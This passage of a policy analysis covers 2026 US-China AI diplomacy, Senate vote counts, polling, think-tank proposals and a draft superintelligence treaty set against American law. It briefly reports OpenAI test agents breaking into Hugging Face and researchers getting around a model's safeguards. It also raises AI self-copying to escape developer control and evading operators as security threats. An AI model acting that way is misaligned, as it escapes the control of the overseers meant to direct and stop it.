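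Some of the harshest criticism of the summit came from Democrats. Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" on trade. Jeff Merkley, also of Oregon, attacked Republicans for blocking a resolution against Chinese repression abroad during Xi's visit. Democrats who want AI diplomacy may not vote for an agreement Trump negotiates, particularly if it is tied to trade concessions or chip sales.

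### The vote count from January 2027

Democrats, the party that wrote the letters, gained seats in both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. They gained nine seats in the Senate and will hold 56 in the next Congress, counting independents who sit with them, to the Republicans' 44 (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026). In the House, they won at least 258 of the 435 seats, their largest majority since the 1992 election (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026).

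The figures below assume that every member votes and every Democrat is in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed | Republicans who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 56 | 11 | 34 of 44 |
| Cloture on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 41 of 44 |
| Final Senate vote on a bill | 51 | 56 | 0 | None alone |
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | At least 258 | 0 | None alone |
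| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 34 of 44 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | At least 258 | Up to 32 | 146 of at most 177 |

A treaty would need votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans. Nearly a third of Republicans voted for New START, a share that would be enough, but only 7% voted for the test ban treaty. That share would now mean three Republican votes, too few even for cloture. Absences could slightly reduce the number of votes needed, as they did for New START.

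An agreement approved by ordinary law looks much easier to pass, because Republicans could block it only by holding together 41 of their 44 senators. The new majority would also control the committees, and a Democratic chair of the Foreign Relations Committee would be unlikely to hold up an AI treaty for two years, as Jesse Helms did with the nuclear test ban treaty. Meeks is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

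The table's weakest assumption is that all Democrats would vote yes. Van Hollen's letter had 17 signers, a number equal to less than a third of the new caucus. Democrats gained seats in nine states, eight of which Trump won in 2024, including Texas, Kansas and Mississippi. Senators from those eight states may not want to defend an agreement with China. If five Democrats voted no, a treaty would need 16 Republican votes and cloture would need nine.

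The president matters more than the vote count, because a Democratic majority cannot make Trump sign an AI treaty he does not want, and his term runs until January 2029. If he did want one, he could probably find 11 Republican senators to vote for it, though he might have more trouble keeping Democrats from voting against a deal they thought too generous to China.

Democrats could still try to pass American rules, such as mandatory testing, and hope that China adopted similar ones. Trump could veto them, and an override would need 11 Republican senators, as many as a treaty would, plus up to 32 House Republicans. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in January 2021, but that bill had strong support from both parties. An AI safety law that Trump called a threat to the American lead would probably attract fewer Republicans.

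A Democratic president elected in 2028 would be willing to negotiate, but Republicans would have less reason to support an agreement than under a Republican president. A third of the Senate's seats are also up for election that year, so the count of 56 may not hold.

### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll described by Bull (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. Among Republicans, the split was 73% to 18%.

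That question overstates support for an agreement because it does not make respondents weigh safety against any drawback. A Politico poll came closer to the choice senators would face. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% in that poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether the United States should slow down to reduce the risk if it might fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

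Attitudes to China have softened. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed Americans from 10 to 21 July 2026 and found that 57% favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China, while 40% wanted to limit the growth of its power. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, breaks the results down by political group:

| Group | Majority view | Share |
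|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | Cooperate with China | 72% |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | Cooperate with China | 64% |
| Republicans outside the MAGA movement | Cooperate with China | 57% |
| MAGA Republicans | Limit China's power | 63% |

MAGA supporters made up 61% of the Republicans in that survey, and Republican senators have to face these voters in primaries. A Brookings survey published in December found a similar party divide, with Democrats favouring cooperation and Republicans wanting to keep the American advantage (EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*).

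Americans can also want to work with China without trusting it. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll taken from 20 to 23 November, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen. In it, 28% of Americans called China an enemy, 32% called it unfriendly, and only 21% considered it friendly or an ally. People who see China as an enemy or unfriendly might support an agreement that American inspectors could check but oppose one that depended on China's word.

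None of these questions asked about an AI agreement with China, and the answers would probably depend on the wording. A pause that "both countries verify" would sound much better than one that "stops American companies". Even clear majority support among the public might not change many votes in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 although it was popular.

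## What American and Chinese leaders have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

While Congress worked on chip bills, presidents made several small agreements with China on AI. Joe Biden reached one with Xi Jinping in November 2024, and Donald Trump added others around three meetings with Xi in 2026. These agreements don't limit what a company may train or release, and they are political commitments, so they have no legal force and needed no vote in Congress.

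The May 2026 meeting led only to a promise of talks. For the other three, the American and Chinese governments gave these accounts:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
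| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails are good, and humans must take part in military decisions | The two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

### Nuclear weapons: a statement and a statute

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. The White House announced that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point. The two leaders also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently.

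The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment, so Washington's gain was that China now made it too. But China had suspended formal talks on nuclear arms control that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, which left the two governments without a regular forum for working out details. The statement did not define control. A leader with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning of an attack still makes the decision, even if it rests mostly on the computer's analysis. The statement also did not provide for verification, and neither country is likely to show the other the software in its nuclear command system.

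Five weeks later Congress put its own version into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December. The act declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how the weapons function, how the armed forces confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The act is mostly about what happens after the president has decided, whereas the Lima statement covers the decision itself.

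The act is an example of a parallel measure. Congress set a policy for American forces that does not depend on China, and the policy stays in place under any president until Congress changes it. The House passed the act by 281 to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, but members were voting on the whole defence budget, and few would have based their vote on one clause about AI.

The clause is weak in other ways. It declares a policy without withholding money or setting a penalty, so a court would be unlikely to enforce it. It also required no change in practice, because the United States already kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Congress would find it much harder to pass a parallel measure that stopped American companies from doing something they wanted to do.

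### Beijing, May 2026: a promise to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Two days later, the White House said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They agreed after the summit to set up a government dialogue on AI, according to Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

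American reactions were cautious. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, found few major new deals and expected future meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. The specialists in DigiChina's Stanford-hosted forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were also unsure how much the new channels would achieve. By contrast, a 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

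Meanwhile, other parts of the US government were taking a much harder line. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed new sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

The two governments argued over the summer about the purpose of the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators suggested that Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. In late August Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, previewed an agenda that reportedly included keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. American officials also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks.

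*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a post by Chinese state television that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. The first was that the talks separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States prove its rules applied equally to its own companies. The broadcaster asked why Washington did not first investigate firms such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits.

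### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, in a fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It said the next exchange would take place by November and that the two countries had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

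Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version and lists the AI dialogue seventh. Its promises match the American ones. The White House had announced that both sides would adopt the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

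Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. This difference is harmless in a fact sheet but could cause trouble in a binding agreement. A clause banning "super intelligence" could apply only to a hypothetical future system or to every chatbot, depending on whose definition applied.

The incident channel also lacks working rules. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In July, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It is unclear whether the United States would have to report such a case if the victim were American or the company had already stopped the attack. The government would also depend on the company to tell it quickly.

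Some people compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 through a memorandum that never went to the Senate. The hotline has lasted because it is useful to both countries and restricts neither. But a channel works only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023.

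According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the attention to working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable. The American political scientist Sarah Kreps was less optimistic. She told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard "to take aggressive action together".

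### Shenzhen, November 2026: guardrails and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump told reporters that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he thought some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. He also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so he may have meant guardrails that place no legal duties on American companies.

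The next day Bessent told CNBC about a further agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in different ways. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

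A promise to keep humans involved in "any" military decision is broader than one that covers only major operations. Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a person would react too slowly. Putting AI in control of such a gun would break the first promise but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each target or approving the whole operation once at the start.

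In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words in Washington in September. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Xi's statement is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general principle that does not commit the Chinese armed forces to anything specific.

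*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. The evidence for the agreement comes from Bessent's interview and is much weaker than the evidence for the Lima statement, which both governments published in matching words. China may well have agreed during the talks, but American officials would struggle to hold it to a promise that only the US has described.

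On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on peace. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes its contents as reform of the United Nations, more refined fuel, immunity from international courts and the old statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Although the United States and China were able to agree on a joint text that day, it apparently left out the promise on military AI.

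The agreement did not soften American policy on chips. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including through rented data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, which he said had nothing to do with competition.

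### What Congress could do about these agreements

Congress has no fixed statutory period to review AI agreements like the one the 2015 review act gave it for Iran's nuclear programme. Such a law would also have had little to delay, because Trump did not waive sanctions, spend large sums or change any rule for American companies in return for these understandings. A member of Congress who wanted to stop the dialogue would have had to seek a ban on funding it, like the one on NASA's work with China.

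The senators who attacked the meetings mostly objected to things other than AI. In September Democrats criticised Trump over trade and Chinese repression. In November Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment", but he was objecting to the three-way meeting, not the AI understanding. Many Democrats wanted Trump to go further on AI, as their letters before Xi's visit had shown.

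Congress might have trouble finding out exactly what Trump promised. The law on reporting international agreements probably does not cover a fact sheet that one government writes for the press. The law also has gaps for oral promises and Defense Department instruments, so the military agreement and the planned memorandum between the two militaries could go unreported.

From January, Democratic committee chairs could hold hearings and ask Bessent which of his versions of the promise Xi accepted. This modest form of review could be useful because both armed forces can more easily follow a promise if they agree on what it means.

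### R Street: talk, but sign nothing

The week before the Beijing summit, the free-market R Street Institute welcomed talks on AI but opposed any formal agreement. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that an agreement constrains the countries that honour it, which gives an advantage to any that cheat.

R Street thinks an AI agreement could fail in the same ways as two earlier arms treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving and began building without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ warfare programmes in history. R Street argues that inspectors could not tell a lawful AI research programme from an illegal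 one, and that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage to measure.

The examples are weaker evidence against agreements than they first appear. Congress did not authorise building the navy up to the treaty's limits until 1934, so the treaty was only one reason the American fleet was small. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because he thought the United States did not need them. The convention also had no inspections, so it is a good argument against an AI agreement without verification but a weaker one against an agreement with it.

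R Street's doubts about verification are harder to answer. Governments can count chips and look for data centres that use large amounts of electricity, so they have something measurable to limit, much as naval treaties limited tonnage. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would constrain capability less each year.

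R Street supports crisis channels and efforts to build consensus on military AI, since neither would slow American companies. That is close to what Trump has done. The institute also complained that China had sent diplomats instead of technical experts to its talks with the Biden administration, and that Trump had then chosen the Treasury to lead for the United States. It worried that finance officials would want measurable commitments to announce at a summit, though they have announced very few so far.

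### Carnegie: safety in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, also thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, but he expects more from talks than R Street does. In the approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments talk mainly to help each other do this.

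For example, they could share ways to test whether a model can help design a new pathogen or evade its operators' control. Testing for an ability sometimes teaches people how to build it, so officials would have to compare the gain in safety with the gain in capability. Sheehan suggests a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

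Talks would also show each government what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders tend to assume their rival is ignoring safety. Sheehan thinks people who discuss a risk in detail can usually tell whether the other side has worked on it seriously, though he does not expect American officials to believe Chinese promises.

Both countries have adopted some measures of this kind. China requires developers to register many models and submit them to tests. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration has gone beyond its June 2026 order on voluntary testing and created a secret licensing system in practice. The center says the administration used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but exempted Chinese open-weight models.

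If that account is right, the United States restricts its own developers more than Congress or China can easily see. Secret rules can make American models safer, but they can't reassure Beijing or give Chinese regulators anything to copy. Publishing the rules would have few drawbacks and would not require a treaty.

Sheehan would refuse to trade chip controls for Chinese action on safety. He argues that safety problems keep changing, so a government that acts only to win a concession will do the work badly. This is a good reason not to accept a vague promise of better testing in exchange for chip controls, but a weaker reason to reject a limit that inspectors could measure, such as a cap on training runs. China's motives would matter less if the United States could check compliance.

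His approach also has a gap, which he partly acknowledges by writing that it might prove insufficient. A country gains from testing its own models even if its rival does not, but it may lose by slowing down alone. Bessent raised this concern on 8 September when he ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If each government would slow down only when the other did, both would keep racing under parallel measures, and an agreement would be the obvious remedy.

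### Center for American Progress: discussing the pace

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to address that problem directly. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The think tank proposed five results short of a treaty, which it did not expect. They were mostly about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

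| Proposal | What the two governments announced in September |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An incident channel, without rules for its use |
| A shared definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A broader dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again by November |
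| A joint declaration that both countries should publish research on aligning and controlling AI | Nothing |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Nothing |

The governments adopted the parts that committed them to communicate and left out the parts that would have moved them towards a limit. The missing definition may matter most, because it was also China's first condition. Washington and Beijing could probably agree that an AI system that copies itself to escape its developer's control is a security threat. They would find it harder to agree about a cheap Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking skills, which American officials see as a danger and Chinese officials see as a successful export.

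The think tank argues that China has selfish reasons to take part. A rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The Party probably worries more about American laboratories, which it does not control, than about its own. On that view, a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in might do more to persuade Chinese officials than a lecture on safety.

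It also argues that the United States has gone a long way towards meeting China's second condition. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But these are state actions, and the federal government could not promise China that Illinois would keep its law. A later act of Congress could also override it.

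Publishing safety research would be the easiest proposal for one country to carry out alone. Even if only American laboratories published their control methods, Chinese models might become safer, which would benefit Americans. Companies might resist if the research also revealed how their models work.

### Markey: promises and later presidents

All three think tanks wrote about what the current governments should do. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out in 2023 that a president's promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons does not bind later presidents. As a House member, Markey had led the opposition to the 1985 nuclear agreement with China, partly because its assurances were only oral.

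That year Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to prohibit federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it and instead adopted the milder policy statement in the 2025 defence act. A spending ban would have been much stronger because it would have denied the Pentagon the money to build such a system, even if a later president wanted one.

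Trump's understandings with Xi are especially vulnerable to a change of leader. In Shenzhen he told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's successor could easily keep the dialogue and the incident channel, but would have no legal duty to do so and might not know what the spoken promise on military decisions was.

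Congress could reduce that uncertainty by writing the promise into American law, preferably with a clear definition of a major military action. The law would bind later American presidents but not China's leaders, so its supporters would have to argue that the rule is a good one even if only the United States has to follow it.

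## A draft treaty on superintelligence put through American procedure

The understandings Trump and Xi reached in 2026 needed no vote in Congress because they required nothing of American companies, whereas a binding halt to the most dangerous AI work would require a great deal of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out such a halt in a draft treaty of 15 articles. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that most other countries would eventually join.

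Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft treaty does not exist, and that adopting it would mean giving up the American lead in AI. The draft is still a useful test case because its duties are specific enough to compare one by one with American law.

### What the draft requires

The draft measures the size of a training run in computing operations:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** each country bans the run. It also bans further training of existing models above 10²³.
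- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²²:** developers need no permission.

By Luong's figures for 2025, the largest American training run used about 500 times the banned amount and the largest Chinese run about 15 times. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

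The draft treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the banned level. Countries would have 120 days to find and register larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

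The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft would prohibit work on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and nobody could fund, teach or publish such work. It would also restrict research on better AI chips, but specialised work in fields such as medicine could continue.

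An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. The agreement would have no end date, and a country could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### What American law would have to supply

An agreement like this would need either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an ordinary law passed by Congress. Most of its duties would need further action.

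| Duty | What the United States would need |
|---|---|
| Ban or approve training runs | A statute that binds companies and sets penalties |
| Register clusters and move small ones | A statute, and probably money to compensate owners |
| Track chips from factory to data centre | Existing law for exports; a new statute for production and domestic sales |
| Restrict research | A statute with penalties, which researchers would challenge in court |
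| Admit inspectors to private data centres | A statute on access and warrants, and money for American escorts |
| Pay a share of the coalition's budget | Money from Congress |
| Share intelligence and apply the limits to federal laboratories | Mostly executive orders |

The draft also covers military data centres, though it would allow less intrusive checks there. The 1961 arms control statute would therefore probably rule out a sole executive agreement.

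Senators would find several clauses hard to accept even if they wanted a halt. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, so one American and one Chinese representative could change the text without the Senate. In an emergency, the head of the technical body, acting alone, could change the computing limits for 30 days. When the Senate approved New START, it insisted on consultation before much smaller technical changes.

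Inspections of suspected secret sites would be another difficulty, because the council would have to approve each one by consensus and China could veto a search of its own territory. Richard Lugar's objection to the test ban's inspections would also apply. Scher and colleagues modeled their draft on the chemical weapons treaty but left out its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would answer the objection, but the United States would then have to accept Chinese requests it disliked.

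The "Protective Actions" clause would probably cause the most trouble. It would let a country sabotage or bomb a facility as a last resort if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence there, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Read literally, that promise would cover a Chinese strike on an American data centre. Scher and colleagues included the clause because they think an explicit threat deters better than an implied one. The Senate would almost certainly demand that the clause be removed.

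### Why a company could ignore the treaty

Even if the Senate consented, an American laboratory could probably start a training run the treaty prohibits the next day without breaking American law, because of the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Medellín v. Texas*.

José Medellín was a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. The police had not told him he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply.

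The Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the ruling nor Bush's memorandum bound Texas. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act later, not as an order to judges. A president could not turn such a promise into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August, which left the United States in breach of its obligation.

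Under the draft's main limits, each country "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the thresholds and to pass whatever laws it needs to punish forbidden research. Judges would very likely read these clauses as promises that Congress would still have to carry out.

Congress could take a long time to pass the law implementing the treaty. It passed the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, about 18 months after the convention took effect in April 1997. The AI draft gives countries only 120 days to round up their chips. The Senate could solve this by making its consent conditional on Congress passing the implementing law before the president ratifies.

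### Inspectors in private buildings

The 1998 chemical weapons law is the best American model for admitting international inspectors to private property. It works as follows:

1. The government first asks the owner for consent.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection of a declared site, officials must get an administrative warrant from a judge. This requires less evidence than a criminal search.
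3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country has requested because it suspects cheating, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
4. An owner who loses property or trade secrets because of an inspection can seek compensation from the United States.

The Senate had demanded the warrant rules in 1997 as a condition of its consent. Congress also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, and let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. These protections helped make the treaty acceptable in the United States, but they weakened it because other countries could claim the same exceptions. A similar exception in an AI treaty could let either president close the most important data centres to inspectors.

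Routine inspections of data centres should be manageable. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in every American commercial nuclear plant. Congress could likewise require licences for large data centres and make access for inspectors a condition. But unlike the nuclear inspectors, who are American officials, the data centre inspectors would include Chinese officials working in buildings that hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world.

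Surprise inspections would be harder. The draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. An American judge would want evidence first, and the evidence might be Chinese intelligence that Beijing would not show to a court.

Physical access to data centres would matter a great deal at the start. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), most technical ways of checking AI chips remotely still need years of research, but inspectors on site can often make up for this. One suggestion in the paper, which would protect secrets unusually well, is to slow the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can answer users' questions but can't work together on a large training run. Inspectors could then check the equipment without reading a company's code.

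### Constitutional objections

No treaty can override the Bill of Rights, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Companies and researchers would therefore have several grounds to sue over the implementing law.

**Free speech.** The ban on publishing and teaching research is the most vulnerable part of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created, even by someone outside government. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs because much of it is already public and has ordinary uses. A law that restricted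 large experiments and federal funding, but not papers, would be easier to defend in court, but it would allow some of the progress the draft is meant to stop.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could use eminent domain to gather chips into monitored sites. A rule that only limits how owners use their chips might not count as a taking, but companies would surely argue that it did. They have invested so much that even a partial defeat in court could be expensive for the government.

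**Foreign lawmaking.** An American company might object that officials in an international body had changed the limit the company must obey. In a 2006 case about the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the treaty's members as enforceable American law because it thought doing so would raise serious constitutional problems. Congress could avoid these problems by having an American agency adopt each new limit as a regulation. That would slow the changes down, though the short review Congress uses for some nuclear arrangements would shorten the delay.

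### The June 2026 shutdown and other existing powers

A president already has some power over AI models, and the Trump administration used it in June 2026 to restrict two of the best ones. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and did so. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days.

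*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the letter followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Some people suspected retaliation because the company was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

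The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on "deemed export" rules, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rasser considers this legal basis weak. When a foreign customer queries a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that no statute authorised the order.

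Even if the order was legal, the government could not use the same power to carry out most of the draft, because the power covers foreigners' access to a model and the draft limits training. A company could still train a model of any size with American staff and offer it only to Americans. However, many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so a strict licensing rule could disrupt a laboratory's work.

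Export law suits the draft's rules on chips better, because the 2018 act expressly lets the government restrict exports to meet international obligations. The Defense Production Act could help with reporting. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither law clearly lets a president forbid a training run inside the United States.

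The shutdown showed that an administration opposed to AI regulation will still stop a model it considers dangerous. It would not reassure China much, because the government acted under a disputed power, gave few reasons and reversed itself within three weeks. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and have clear emergency powers. Such an agency could also enforce an international limit.

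### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had itself asked, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for a law that would let the government block the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the company's ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

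*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI employees' open letter of July, asked for the tools to set a pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow how fast they make models more capable so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The government could also block risky training runs or releases.

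The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Their proposal is closer to the draft treaty than Amodei's plan is, but it would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count computing operations more easily than they can measure intelligence.

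David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape rules to suit themselves. Sacks argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses that build many small custom models cannot. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* had quoted Sacks as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

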